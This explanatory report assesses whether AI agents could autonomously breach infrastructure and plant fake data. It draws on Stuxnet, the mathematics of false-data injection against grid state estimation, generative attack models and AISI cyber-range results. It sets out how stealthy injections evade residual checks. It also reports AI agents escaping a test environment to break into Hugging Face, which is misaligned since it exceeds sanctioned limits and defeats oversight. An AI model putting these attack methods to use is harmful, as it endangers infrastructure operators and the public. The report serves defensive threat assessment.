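# Could AI systems break into digital infrastructure and fill it with fake data on their own?

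## What the claim means and what it would take

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, built to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. A Belarusian antivirus company reported it in June 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The worm reprogrammed industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves, drive motors and read sensors, to put destructive strain on the plant's centrifuges. One version also fed the control room false readings that showed the plant running normally. Stuxnet contained no AI, but it is one of the best-documented attacks to combine a break-in with fake data, and the two parts of the job were very unequal.

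In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the control-system security specialist Ralph Langner reconstructed the attack from the code and from footage of the plant. The version that faked readings was the earlier one, which somebody had uploaded to a virus-scanning site in 2007. It targeted the valves that protect the centrifuges from excess pressure. Its code sat on the controller between the sensors and the plant's own control program, a position security engineers call "man in the middle". It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then closed valves to raise the pressure while playing those 21 seconds in a loop to the control program, the alarms and the operators' screens. In *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011), the Langner Group noted that the security company Symantec had verified the pre-recorded input.

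The version of Stuxnet that came to light in 2010 changed the speed of the rotors, from the normal 63,000 revolutions a minute up to 84,600 for a quarter of an hour and, about a month later, down to 120 and back up. It suspended the plant's control program, which refreshed the numbers in the controller's memory, so any screen that read from that memory would have kept showing the old speed without anyone fabricating data. Popular accounts usually say that this version replayed recorded readings, but it did not.

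How much damage either version did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem in at least 11 cascades (groups of 164 linked centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to ten per cent of centrifuges of this model broke each year in normal use, and Langner points out that outsiders don't know how many controllers the worm reached.

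The fake data came to 21 seconds of old readings, and nearly all the effort went into putting them in place. The attackers also had to falsify other pressure sensors, probably by altering their calibration, because those would otherwise have shown alarming values and shut the process down. Langner reads this as a sign of deep knowledge of the plant. The early version got in only if someone installed it on an engineer's computer or opened an infected project file there. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues likewise found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it spread only through project files. The later version spread by itself, but this took more resources. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* lists four Windows flaws for which Microsoft had no fix, two stolen certificates that made the worm's files look like legitimate software, and a method of travelling on removable drives to computers with no network connection.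 Symantec guessed that the attackers had built a replica of the plant's control equipment to test on, and that the work took perhaps six months and five to ten core developers.

Langner did not expect that requirement to last. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes his prediction that the skill needed to use such code would "drop dramatically" once experts had packaged it into point-and-click tools. An AI that could write and adapt the code would reduce the skill needed much further.

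### The strong claim and the weaker ones

An AI agent is a language model, connected to software tools, that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) uses a similar definition from IBM, which distinguishes agents by their need for only limited supervision.

The strong claim is that an AI agent, with no human direction, could take over many systems and fill them with fabricated data that people and machines accept as genuine. Each part of this claim can be weakened. The agent might get into only one network or fake only one kind of data, such as a single company's invoices, or a human might set the goal and leave the rest to the agent.

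The weaker forms can still do serious harm (Stuxnet was aimed at one plant, Natanz), but evidence for them does not establish the strong form. An agent that breaks into hundreds of companies through the same software flaw has shown that it can reach many targets, but not that it can fake records an accountant would believe. Breaking in, producing convincing fake data and getting that data accepted are separate abilities, and a system may be good at one and poor at another. At Natanz, for example, producing the fake data took almost no effort, but getting it accepted depended on where the attackers had managed to put their code.

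### Five steps

An attacker starting from outside has to gain a foothold, reach a system that matters, get write access to it, supply data that passes any checks on it, and avoid detection even though other sources could contradict the data.

A foothold is the first point of access inside a network. Attackers often get one by phishing, which is sending a message that tricks somebody into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. They also use exploits, which are pieces of code or input that use a software flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw for which the software's maker has no fix yet. It becomes an n-day when a fix exists but some users have not installed it. Many intrusions use more ordinary methods than zero-days, though zero-days get most of the attention. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites a report by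 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on the year to August 2026, which found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with an exploit against an application open to the internet, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that the autonomous tools the NCSC has seen in real incidents since September 2026 mostly try weak passwords and exposed interfaces.

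The first machine an attacker breaks into is seldom the one they want. From an employee's laptop, they have to move to other machines, collecting passwords and permissions. In an office network, the usual target is a domain administrator account, which controls the other accounts and machines. This can happen quickly. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that in an August 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, the attacker went from a foothold to domain administrator within minutes, and had probably used AI tools to build the exploit and the list of targets. Yeni Şafak's *Italy Warns of Autonomous AI Agents in Cyberattacks* reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency has observed agents combining several individually minor flaws to get deeper into a network. Progress is slower when the target has no network connection, which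 is why Stuxnet used removable drives.

Faking data requires write access, the permission or ability to change what a system stores or reports, while stealing it requires only permission to read it. An intruder can therefore be well inside a network and still be unable to falsify the data that matters. Similarly, a clerk may be able to look up a laboratory result but not alter it. At Natanz, operators watched the plant through monitoring software known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), but the worm tampered with the controllers underneath, and the software displayed whatever data the controllers held.

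False data injection means placing fabricated data in a system so that the system treats it as genuine. Many systems reject values outside a plausible range, and some compare each measurement mathematically with related ones. Stuxnet's replayed values could pass a range check because they were real readings recorded earlier. A digital signature is harder to get past. It is a code attached to data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Stuxnet's makers got past signature checks by using the two stolen certificates.

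The fake data then has to withstand any check the attacker does not control. Langner thinks staff at Natanz could have heard the rotor attack if they had taken off their protective headsets in the hall, because the sound changes noticeably when 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again. An engineer who ran the controller's diagnostics would eventually have found the suspended program. Similarly, a bank's customers can compare a falsified balance with their own statements.

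If the steps were independent, an attacker with an 80 per cent chance at each would complete all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and one with a 50 per cent chance about one time in thirty. In real attempts the steps are not independent, and some failures hurt the attacker more than others. An agent can try ten thousand passwords on ten thousand machines and lose very little, but a fake reading that fails a check at the fourth step may expose the whole intrusion. An AI agent's speed and volume therefore help most with gaining the foothold and least with staying unnoticed.

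### Who makes the decisions

"Autonomous" means that no human chooses the individual steps, though a human may have set the goal. Stuxnet is hard to classify because it could work without outside instructions, since its target computers were unlikely to have an internet connection, but its makers had chosen its steps in advance. *CAI Fluency* (2025) calls this automation, the execution of predefined tasks, and reserves autonomy for systems that adapt to situations nobody programmed. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade, which Langner judges would have been enough to make Stuxnet's pressure attack useless. An agent that could study the new layout and rewrite the attack might have overcome this change.

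Attacks using AI systems have four levels of autonomy, depending on what share of the decisions humans make. At the lowest level, the AI only advises, by explaining a flaw or drafting a phishing message, and a person carries out the attack.

In the next arrangement, a human directs each stage. The agent scans a network or runs an exploit and reports back, and the human decides what to do next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case near the upper limit of this arrangement, which an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attacker automated 80 to 90 per cent of the effort of an intrusion and left the critical decisions to humans.

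Beyond that, a human sets only the goal. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes attack tools such as ARTEX, in which the user supplies a target and an objective, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reported no known end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. That statement is now out of date, at least for the early steps of an attack. In November 2026 Google described a system called exploit_agent, which it had found on a criminal's unsecured server. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the system compared software before and after each security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit with no human step in between. Some of its language models ran on hardware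 the operator chose, which usually means open-weight models. Developers publish the parameters of these models, so anyone can run them without the developer's oversight.

Finally, there are attacks that no human asked for. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to hack, but only within the test.

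*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) distinguishes between directing a system and setting its goals. If a human authorises each action against each target, the system does not count as an autonomous weapon. Other papers use finer scales. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has six levels, ending in an AI that handles every security task in all conditions, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has five, from AI as a tool to full autonomy. Both place the top level in the future. These scales combine independence with competence, which are better kept separate because a crude attack may run without human involvement and a sophisticated one may have a human approving every command. Read strictly, the strong claim requires an attack that nobody asked for. Most criminal cases don't meet that requirement, because the criminal asked for the attack even if they did little else.

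### Kinds of infrastructure, kinds of fake data

The difficulty of each of the five steps depends on the system. Office networks hold mail, documents, accounting records and payroll. Many employees can edit these, so a stolen account often gives an intruder some write access. Cloud services rent out computers and storage that customers reach over the internet, and a stolen password or key may be enough to get in. TechRadar reports that thieves used victims' cloud accounts to run AI models, costing the victims more than $100,000 a day. Those thieves were stealing computing power, and altering the records in the same accounts would be a separate task.

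Operational technology means the computers that measure and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. Much of it is old. According to ITPro, the energy sector still runs many systems that were not designed to go online, and older equipment may be hard to patch or unable to support modern security controls.

An attacker can reach many organisations through software they share. The PaperCut campaign hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in one product. A supply-chain attack reaches organisations by first compromising software or a supplier that many of them rely on, for example by slipping malicious code into an update.

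Almost anyone can easily contribute to public channels such as social networks, survey panels and software package registries. The first three steps are therefore mostly unnecessary there, and the hard part is getting the fake data believed. Google found a contractor building a platform to manage over 100,000 accounts, with automated agents running thousands of fake personas.

Different kinds of fake data also have to pass different checks. Content for people, such as articles, images and messages, has to look plausible to a reader. Stored records, such as balances, medical files and logs, have to agree with any copies elsewhere. Measurements have to agree with physics and with neighbouring sensors, and code has to run. A fake that fails its check can still do some harm. After the makers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, released security fixes in October 2026, hundreds of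 supposed demonstrations of how to exploit the flaws appeared online. TechRadar reports that they were probably written by AI and did not work, but defenders had to spend time finding that out.

A simulation can show what a system can do under known conditions. Two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network of the UK's AI Security Institute without their cyber safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block misuse). The NCSC cautioned that this did not prove they could compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An incident report shows that something happened at least once, as far as the investigators could see, but gives little information about how often the same method failed. A forecast describes what informed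 people expect. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can check only some of its evidence.

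## Why fabricating data is easier than getting it accepted

Researchers have studied false data injection most closely in power grids, where control centres check incoming readings with a published formula. Anyone who knows the formula can work out which fake readings will pass. Whether they pass depends much more on how many meters the attacker can alter than on how realistic the numbers look.

A control centre receives readings from meters at substations, such as the power flowing along a line or entering the grid at a junction (a "bus"). It uses these to calculate the state of the grid, mainly the voltage at every bus. Operators rely on this calculation, called state estimation, to decide, for example, whether a power station should produce more or whether the grid would survive losing a line. There are many more readings than unknowns, so the control centre can also check the readings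 against each other.

In the simplified linear version, which engineers call the DC model, readings and state are related by

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the small error in each reading. H is a matrix with m rows and n columns that gives the reading each meter should show for any state of the grid. It follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre chooses the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

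x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W holds the weights. If the estimate were exactly right and the meters perfect, they would read Hx̂. The difference between the actual readings and these values, z − Hx̂, is the residual. An alarm goes off if the residual is larger than a threshold, which engineers set so that ordinary meter errors seldom reach it. The software can then discard the reading that fits worst and calculate again.

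This works well against broken meters. But Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can get around it. Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The estimate becomes

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

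which is the same as before. If the true readings would have passed, the fake ones pass too, however large c is. The reason is that Hc is exactly how the readings would have changed if the state of the grid had really shifted by c.

### An example with three meters

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0. H is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average, 10.0. The squared residual is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.02. If the meters typically err by about 0.1, an alarm with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a threshold of about 0.06, so these readings pass.

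An attacker who adds 3 to the first meter alone produces the readings 13.1, 9.9 and 10.0. The estimate rises to 11.0 and the squared residual to 2.1² + 1.1² + 1.0² = 6.62, which sets off the alarm. If the attacker adds 3 to all three meters, the estimate rises to 13.0 but the squared residual stays at 0.02, so the data passes. The first meter's fake value is 13.1 in both cases, so the second attack succeeds because the attacker can also change the other two meters, not because that value is more realistic.

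An attacker with access to the first two meters could add 3 to each, giving readings of 13.1, 12.9 and 10.0, an estimate of 12.0 and a squared residual of 6.02. This sets off the alarm, but the reading that fits worst is the third, the only one the attacker hasn't changed. If the software discards it and recalculates, it will accept 13.0. Power engineers had known for decades that several related errors can make a good meter look faulty, and had developed methods to deal with this. But as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) pointed out in the journal version of their paper, all those methods used the same kind of residual test to decide whether anything was wrong.

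An attacker who alters only one meter has to keep the change small enough to pass as normal error. Adding 0.1 to the first meter's reading brings the squared residual to 0.047, which is below the threshold, but moves the estimate by only 0.03.

### What the attacker needs

The attack on a real grid has two requirements, which Liu, Ning and Reiter themselves call strong. The attacker has to know the current H, which normally only the control centre has. H changes often, because operators take equipment out of service for maintenance and other equipment fails. The attacker also has to alter the readings from enough meters, either by tampering with the meters in person or by changing the readings on their way to the control centre.

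The number of meters an attacker needs to alter depends on whether the attacker can choose them. Any set of more than m − n meters is enough, which means all three in the three-meter example and can mean hundreds in a large grid. An attacker who can choose needs far fewer. In a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter could usually insert a chosen error into one chosen state variable by altering 10 meters. When the error could be anything, an ordinary PC took about 110 milliseconds to find a set of false readings that required altering no more than four meters.

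Once the attacker has the knowledge and the access, making the fake data takes a fraction of a second and requires no AI. However, the simulations used the linear model, which becomes less accurate in large grids. Experienced operators might still notice something odd, according to the paper.

### Tests on real control-room equipment

It was unclear at first whether the attack would work on real software, which uses a more accurate nonlinear model. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010), Teixeira, Dán and colleagues tested it on the software that control centres use, connected to a virtual grid with 14 substations. They tried to falsify the power flow on a line that was rated at 260 megawatts (MW) and carrying about 15 MW. When they changed only that reading, the software missed changes of up to 20 MW, but above 30 MW it flagged the reading and removed it.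 When they changed seven readings together, at five substations, they could falsify the flow by up to 150 MW before the software reacted. At 200 MW it failed to produce an estimate. They calculated the false readings with a crude linear model that ignored the current condition of the grid, so the attacker's knowledge did not have to be perfect.

Some readings were much harder to falsify unnoticed than others. About a third required an attacker to alter only three or four readings in total, and another third required between six and ten. The rest required more than 20 or could not be falsified unnoticed. Adding meters made the attack harder, but every reading that had been vulnerable remained vulnerable.

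However, the test did not include the break-in. Teixeira and colleagues wrote the false values directly into the software's database and assumed an attacker with detailed knowledge of the grid and access to equipment at several substations. They note that an attacker with those resources could probably do worse than falsify readings. This is a serious objection to treating fake data as the main danger, since an intruder who can send commands to the switches may not need to deceive the operators. Fake data is more useful to an attacker who wants the damage to continue unnoticed, as at Natanz, or who wants the operators to cause the damage themselves.

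*Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) tested the second of these aims in an electric company's laboratory, with a commercial firewall between real controllers and operator screens. The researchers hijacked the connections between the controllers and screens and showed the operator a false but consistent picture of the whole system. In every scenario, this misled the operator into actions that led to a blackout or possible equipment damage. Detection systems that look for unusual message sizes, timing, commands or values would have found nothing, because all of these were legitimate. The result is stronger evidence than a simulation because the attack deceived a person, but here too the attackers already had the network access they needed to hijack the connections.

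### Fake readings from trained models

AI might remove the attacker's need to know H. A model trained on old readings can learn how they vary together without a plan of the grid. Early attempts were mediocre. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks Through AC* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) mentions one from 2021 in which only about 55 per cent of the generated attacks passed the residual alarm before further refinement.

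Newer models do better. *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) compared 20 generative models on three simulated test grids, partly to produce attack data for training detectors. On a linear model of a 14-bus grid, at least 86.6 per cent of each generative model's fakes passed the residual alarm. But a second detector, a neural network trained to recognise normal readings, caught nearly all of them, and on a 30-bus grid it caught every one. On a more detailed version of the 14-bus grid, however, 93.5 per cent of the fakes from the best generative models got past it. The performance of this kind of detector can therefore vary greatly between grids, and an attacker may not know in advance how well it will work.

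*GenAI-FDIA* also shows how much a model can still gain from knowing H. Ten of the 20 models included a correction meant to make their output obey the grid's physics. On the 30-bus grid the correction was applied in the wrong units, and for seven of the ten models fewer than 30 per cent of the fakes got past the residual alarm. After a final step that forced each fake into the form Hc, all of them did. That step uses the 2009 result and requires H. The study also varied how much of H the models received, but it doesn't settle how much partial knowledge helps, because the abstract says that less knowledge made the attacks less stealthy, while the detailed results show the fakes moving further from the reference data as the models received more.

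In Liu, Wu and Liu's study, a trained model lets the attacker work from past readings, without a model of the grid. But the attacker has to control far more of the data than in the older attack, which could work with a handful of well-chosen readings. The attacker in this study sits between the substations and the control centre and can replace everything the meters send, which is 591 readings on the 118-bus test grid.

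The residual alarm caught at most 5 per cent of the fakes, about the same as its false-alarm rate. But the fakes agreed with one another too well. Real meters make small random errors, and a model trained to reproduce readings as closely as possible learns the predictable part and smooths the errors away. The typical weighted squared residual of the fakes was between 4 and 44 times smaller than that of genuine readings, as if all three meters in the three-meter example kept reading exactly 13.0. Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower threshold to the alarm, so that it also went off when the readings agreed too well. It then caught between 89 and 99 per cent of the fakes without producing more false alarms.

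As two of the models trained, their fakes went from disagreeing too much to agreeing too much, and they did not reliably evade both thresholds at any stage. The detector caught less, between 70 and 88 per cent, when the meters' errors followed less convenient statistical patterns. An attacker who knew about the lower threshold could try adding random errors back in, which the study did not test. The lower threshold also does not help detect the original attack, because adding Hc to genuine readings leaves their natural errors in place.

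Both studies used simulated data. Razzaque and Hira could not get recordings from real grids because companies treat them as confidential, and an attacker without access to a company's network would have the same difficulty.

Language models can also plan the attacks. In Kellerer and Hagenmeyer's *GridStratLLM*, the models coordinate several pieces of malware, choose which signals to change and by how much, and carry out the changes. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer argue that this lets people without expert knowledge coordinate large attacks. The *GridStratLLM Dataset* contains 436 attacks, 212 of them coordinated, recorded over about 24 hours on a test installation that combined real equipment with simulation, which is closer to practice than a purely numerical study. But the recordings are meant for training detectors, and the 436 attacks are those carried out, not those that deceived an operator.

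An AI agent that broke into a control centre might find both the current layout and a place to change the readings. Skill at breaking in therefore matters most for the strong claim, and a better generator of fake readings adds less.

### Why realism does not help against a signature

Realistic fakes can pass a residual test if the attacker puts them in enough places, but they can't pass a properly implemented digital signature check. If a sensor signs its readings and an attacker changes 10.0 to 13.0 in transit, the signature no longer matches, and the attacker would need the sensor's secret key to make a valid one for 13.0.

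Generative models improve by getting closer to real examples, but a signature with one wrong digit fails just as a random one does. A model trained on millions of signed readings would learn what the readings look like, but nothing that helps it produce the next signature. For widely used signature schemes, the best known way to work out the signing key with conventional computers takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, or about ten billion billion years at a trillion steps a second.

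Attackers can instead get around the signature by finding a flaw in the software that checks it, breaking into the sensor and making it sign whatever they like, or stealing the key. Stuxnet, for example, used two stolen certificates. AI that is good at hacking could help with any of these methods.

A valid signature also doesn't make a reading true. If somebody holds a lighter under a thermometer that signs its readings, it will sign a false temperature, and the pressure sensors at Natanz would have signed their wrong values if the attackers had altered their calibration. Old readings keep their valid signatures, so Stuxnet's 21-second loop would have passed a signature check unless the signatures also covered the time or a running number.

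Realism matters most where the only check on the data is a person looking at it, as with a photograph on a social network. It also matters for a medical scan, but the attacker first has to get the scan into the hospital's records.

### Many targets and chosen targets

An AI agent can attack far more targets than a human team can. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker needs particular targets or can use any. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measured.

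Suppose an agent attacks 1,200 organisations and breaks into 10 per cent of them, or 120. This is an excellent result for a criminal who wants passwords or computing power, and who cares little which 120 they are.

Now suppose the attacker wants people to believe one false figure, and those people compare three independent sources. The agent has to get into all three, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Breaking into any of the other 1,197 organisations doesn't raise that probability. If people go with the majority, the agent needs two of the three sources, and the probability rises to only 2.8 per cent.

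An agent can keep trying without getting tired, which helps it a great deal if defenders don't look at failed attempts, but much less if they do. With ten independent attempts at each source, it would get into all three about 28 per cent of the time if nobody noticed its failures. Suppose instead that each failure has a 20 per cent chance of alerting that source's defenders, who then shut the agent out. Its chance of getting into a given source is then at most about 36 per cent, however often it tries, and its chance of getting into all three is under 5 per cent.

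These calculations assume that the three sources are independent, but often they aren't. If all three run the same program, and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw that lets it in, it has the same chance of breaking into all three, which is a hundred times the original figure. Even if only half of each source's risk comes from the shared program, the chance is about 5 per cent. A shared supplier or administrator password has the same effect. The PaperCut campaign reached so many organisations through a shared weakness of this kind, so an attacker who needs three particular sources should look first for whatever they have in common.

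*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) gives an example from solar power. In 2025, researchers disclosed 46 flaws in the equipment and cloud services of three large makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Attackers could have used these flaws to take over whole fleets of inverters. Thousands of panels on different roofs look like separate sources, but many of their readings may pass through one company's servers. Buying from different suppliers helps less than one would hope. In experiments Xia cites, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

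Xia also simulated what happens when a safety check uses the same data as the system it is checking. An AI agent or other program requests permission for solar installations to feed more power into a local grid, and a separate checker calculates whether the voltage would stay within safe limits. The simulated attacker controlled all the data from the solar installations and knew the operator's model and measurements, but could not tamper with customers' electricity meters. A checker that relied on the falsified data approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, even though it also ran the usual test for bad data. A checker that compared the predicted effect with readings from customers' meters approved 3.1 per cent.

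With the independent readings, the stricter checker also turned down 22 per cent of safe requests, all of them within 1 per cent of the voltage limit. When the attacks were redesigned to defeat it, about 20 per cent of unsafe requests got through, even after Xia had fixed a weakness that those attacks exposed. The checker stopped far more attacks when it used the independent readings to test the safety of a request directly than when the readings were mixed with the falsified data in the general estimate of the grid's state.

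## Tests of AI agents in simulated and live networks

Most evidence on how well AI agents can take control of a network comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks.

Engineers build a range by connecting virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and installing software that a real organisation would use, such as databases and internal websites. They usually plant flaws in a sequence, so that each break-in yields something the attacker needs for the next. For example, a file on the first machine might contain the password to a database on the second. The agent gets an objective, a machine with hacking tools and a limit on its time or computing power, then works alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, runs a series of these ranges. In its account of an incident during its tests in July 2026,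 AISI gives finding a protected piece of data as a typical objective.

Evaluators score the agent on something a program can check. They may count how many planned steps it completed, ask for a secret that only a successful attacker could have, or look for marker files it left on machines it controls. These all measure control over machines or accounts. Neither AISI nor AgentCyberRange and ARTEMIS, two independent tests with different designs, have reported a score for altering an organisation's records unnoticed.

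### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range leaves out most of the work of gaining a foothold. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a little shorter than a word.)

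In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher figures for both models and the first completions of a second range, Cooling Tower.

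| Results from | Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | none |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | none |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not reported |

AISI did not explain why GPT-5.5 had 2 successes in April and 3 in May, but with ten attempts a difference of one means very little. Even Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. If nine successes had been spread at random across the twenty attempts, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about 37 per cent of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

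By July the range was almost too easy to measure further progress in the best models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both nearly completed the whole attack.

The Last Ones had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. An agent in such a range can try every way in without hiding its activity, but that approach would work poorly for planting false records that have to stay unnoticed for months.

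### Cooling Tower

The Cooling Tower range is closer to the kind of target Stuxnet attacked. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of the range that resemble an office network, so, as AISI pointed out, its failure was little evidence of how skilled it was with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

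AISI's posts on these results do not state what the agent finally had to do to the plant or mention false readings. Completing the range therefore shows that an agent could carry out a chain of attacks on a simulated control system, but it is not evidence that an agent could hide the attack from the plant's operators, as Stuxnet did. The range also had no active defenders, so there was probably nobody to deceive.

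### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the US security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the UK's NCSC helped review the security architecture.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the design most fully. The company's corporate, management and research systems each had their own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators used a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and the machines ran endpoint protection software, which detects and blocks malicious activity.

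The agent started on a machine with hacking tools and network access but no account in the company's system. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores instead of the password itself, and an attacker can often log in with the hash alone. AISI gave the models this goal but no hints or internet access.

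The builders of The Last Ones planted a sequence of flaws that leads to the goal, but AISI planted no such route in Zero Energy, so nobody knew whether one existed. The NCSC's review did not find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
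| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports gave only that time, which is about a third of the median time.

These results are far more consistent than those from The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and cost about 40 per cent as much.

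AISI reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them, and wrote or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of Windows. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to remain a challenge for much longer, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

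### How much the conditions helped

A misconfigured router in the test let the models disguise connections from their own machine as connections from inside the company. They could reach protected services, including the servers that manage the company's accounts, without first breaking into any outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details.

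Zero Energy therefore provides almost no evidence about whether agents can gain a foothold from outside. The mistake also weakens the description of the range as having no planted route, because the builders accidentally left the first part of one open. But the models still had to get from the router to the administrator's hash, and the open router was evidently not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming it faced the same one. The next version will fix the mistake and test agents starting both outside and inside the network.

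AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows features that includes Credential Guard, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps password hashes and similar secrets in a part of memory that the rest of Windows can't read. Leaving it off may have made it easier for the models to steal credentials, and we can't tell from the test whether they would have succeeded with it on. The machines also lacked the security updates released from September onwards. This made the range less secure without making it less realistic, since plenty of real organisations are two months behind on updates.

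The lack of human defenders matters more for the strong claim. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security team to watch for alarms, and no person or AI system to respond to an attack. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a security team a fair amount of time to notice something and cut the agent off, although the fastest run could fit into one night. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites the NCSC's view from March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. That was before the Astra models existed, but a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that stealth has improved much less than break-in skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 per cent on tasks in evading detection, up from 51.

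Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with AISI's results, since AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too. The two may define "hardened" differently, and Zero Energy might not meet Irregular's standard because it had an open router and Credential Guard turned off.

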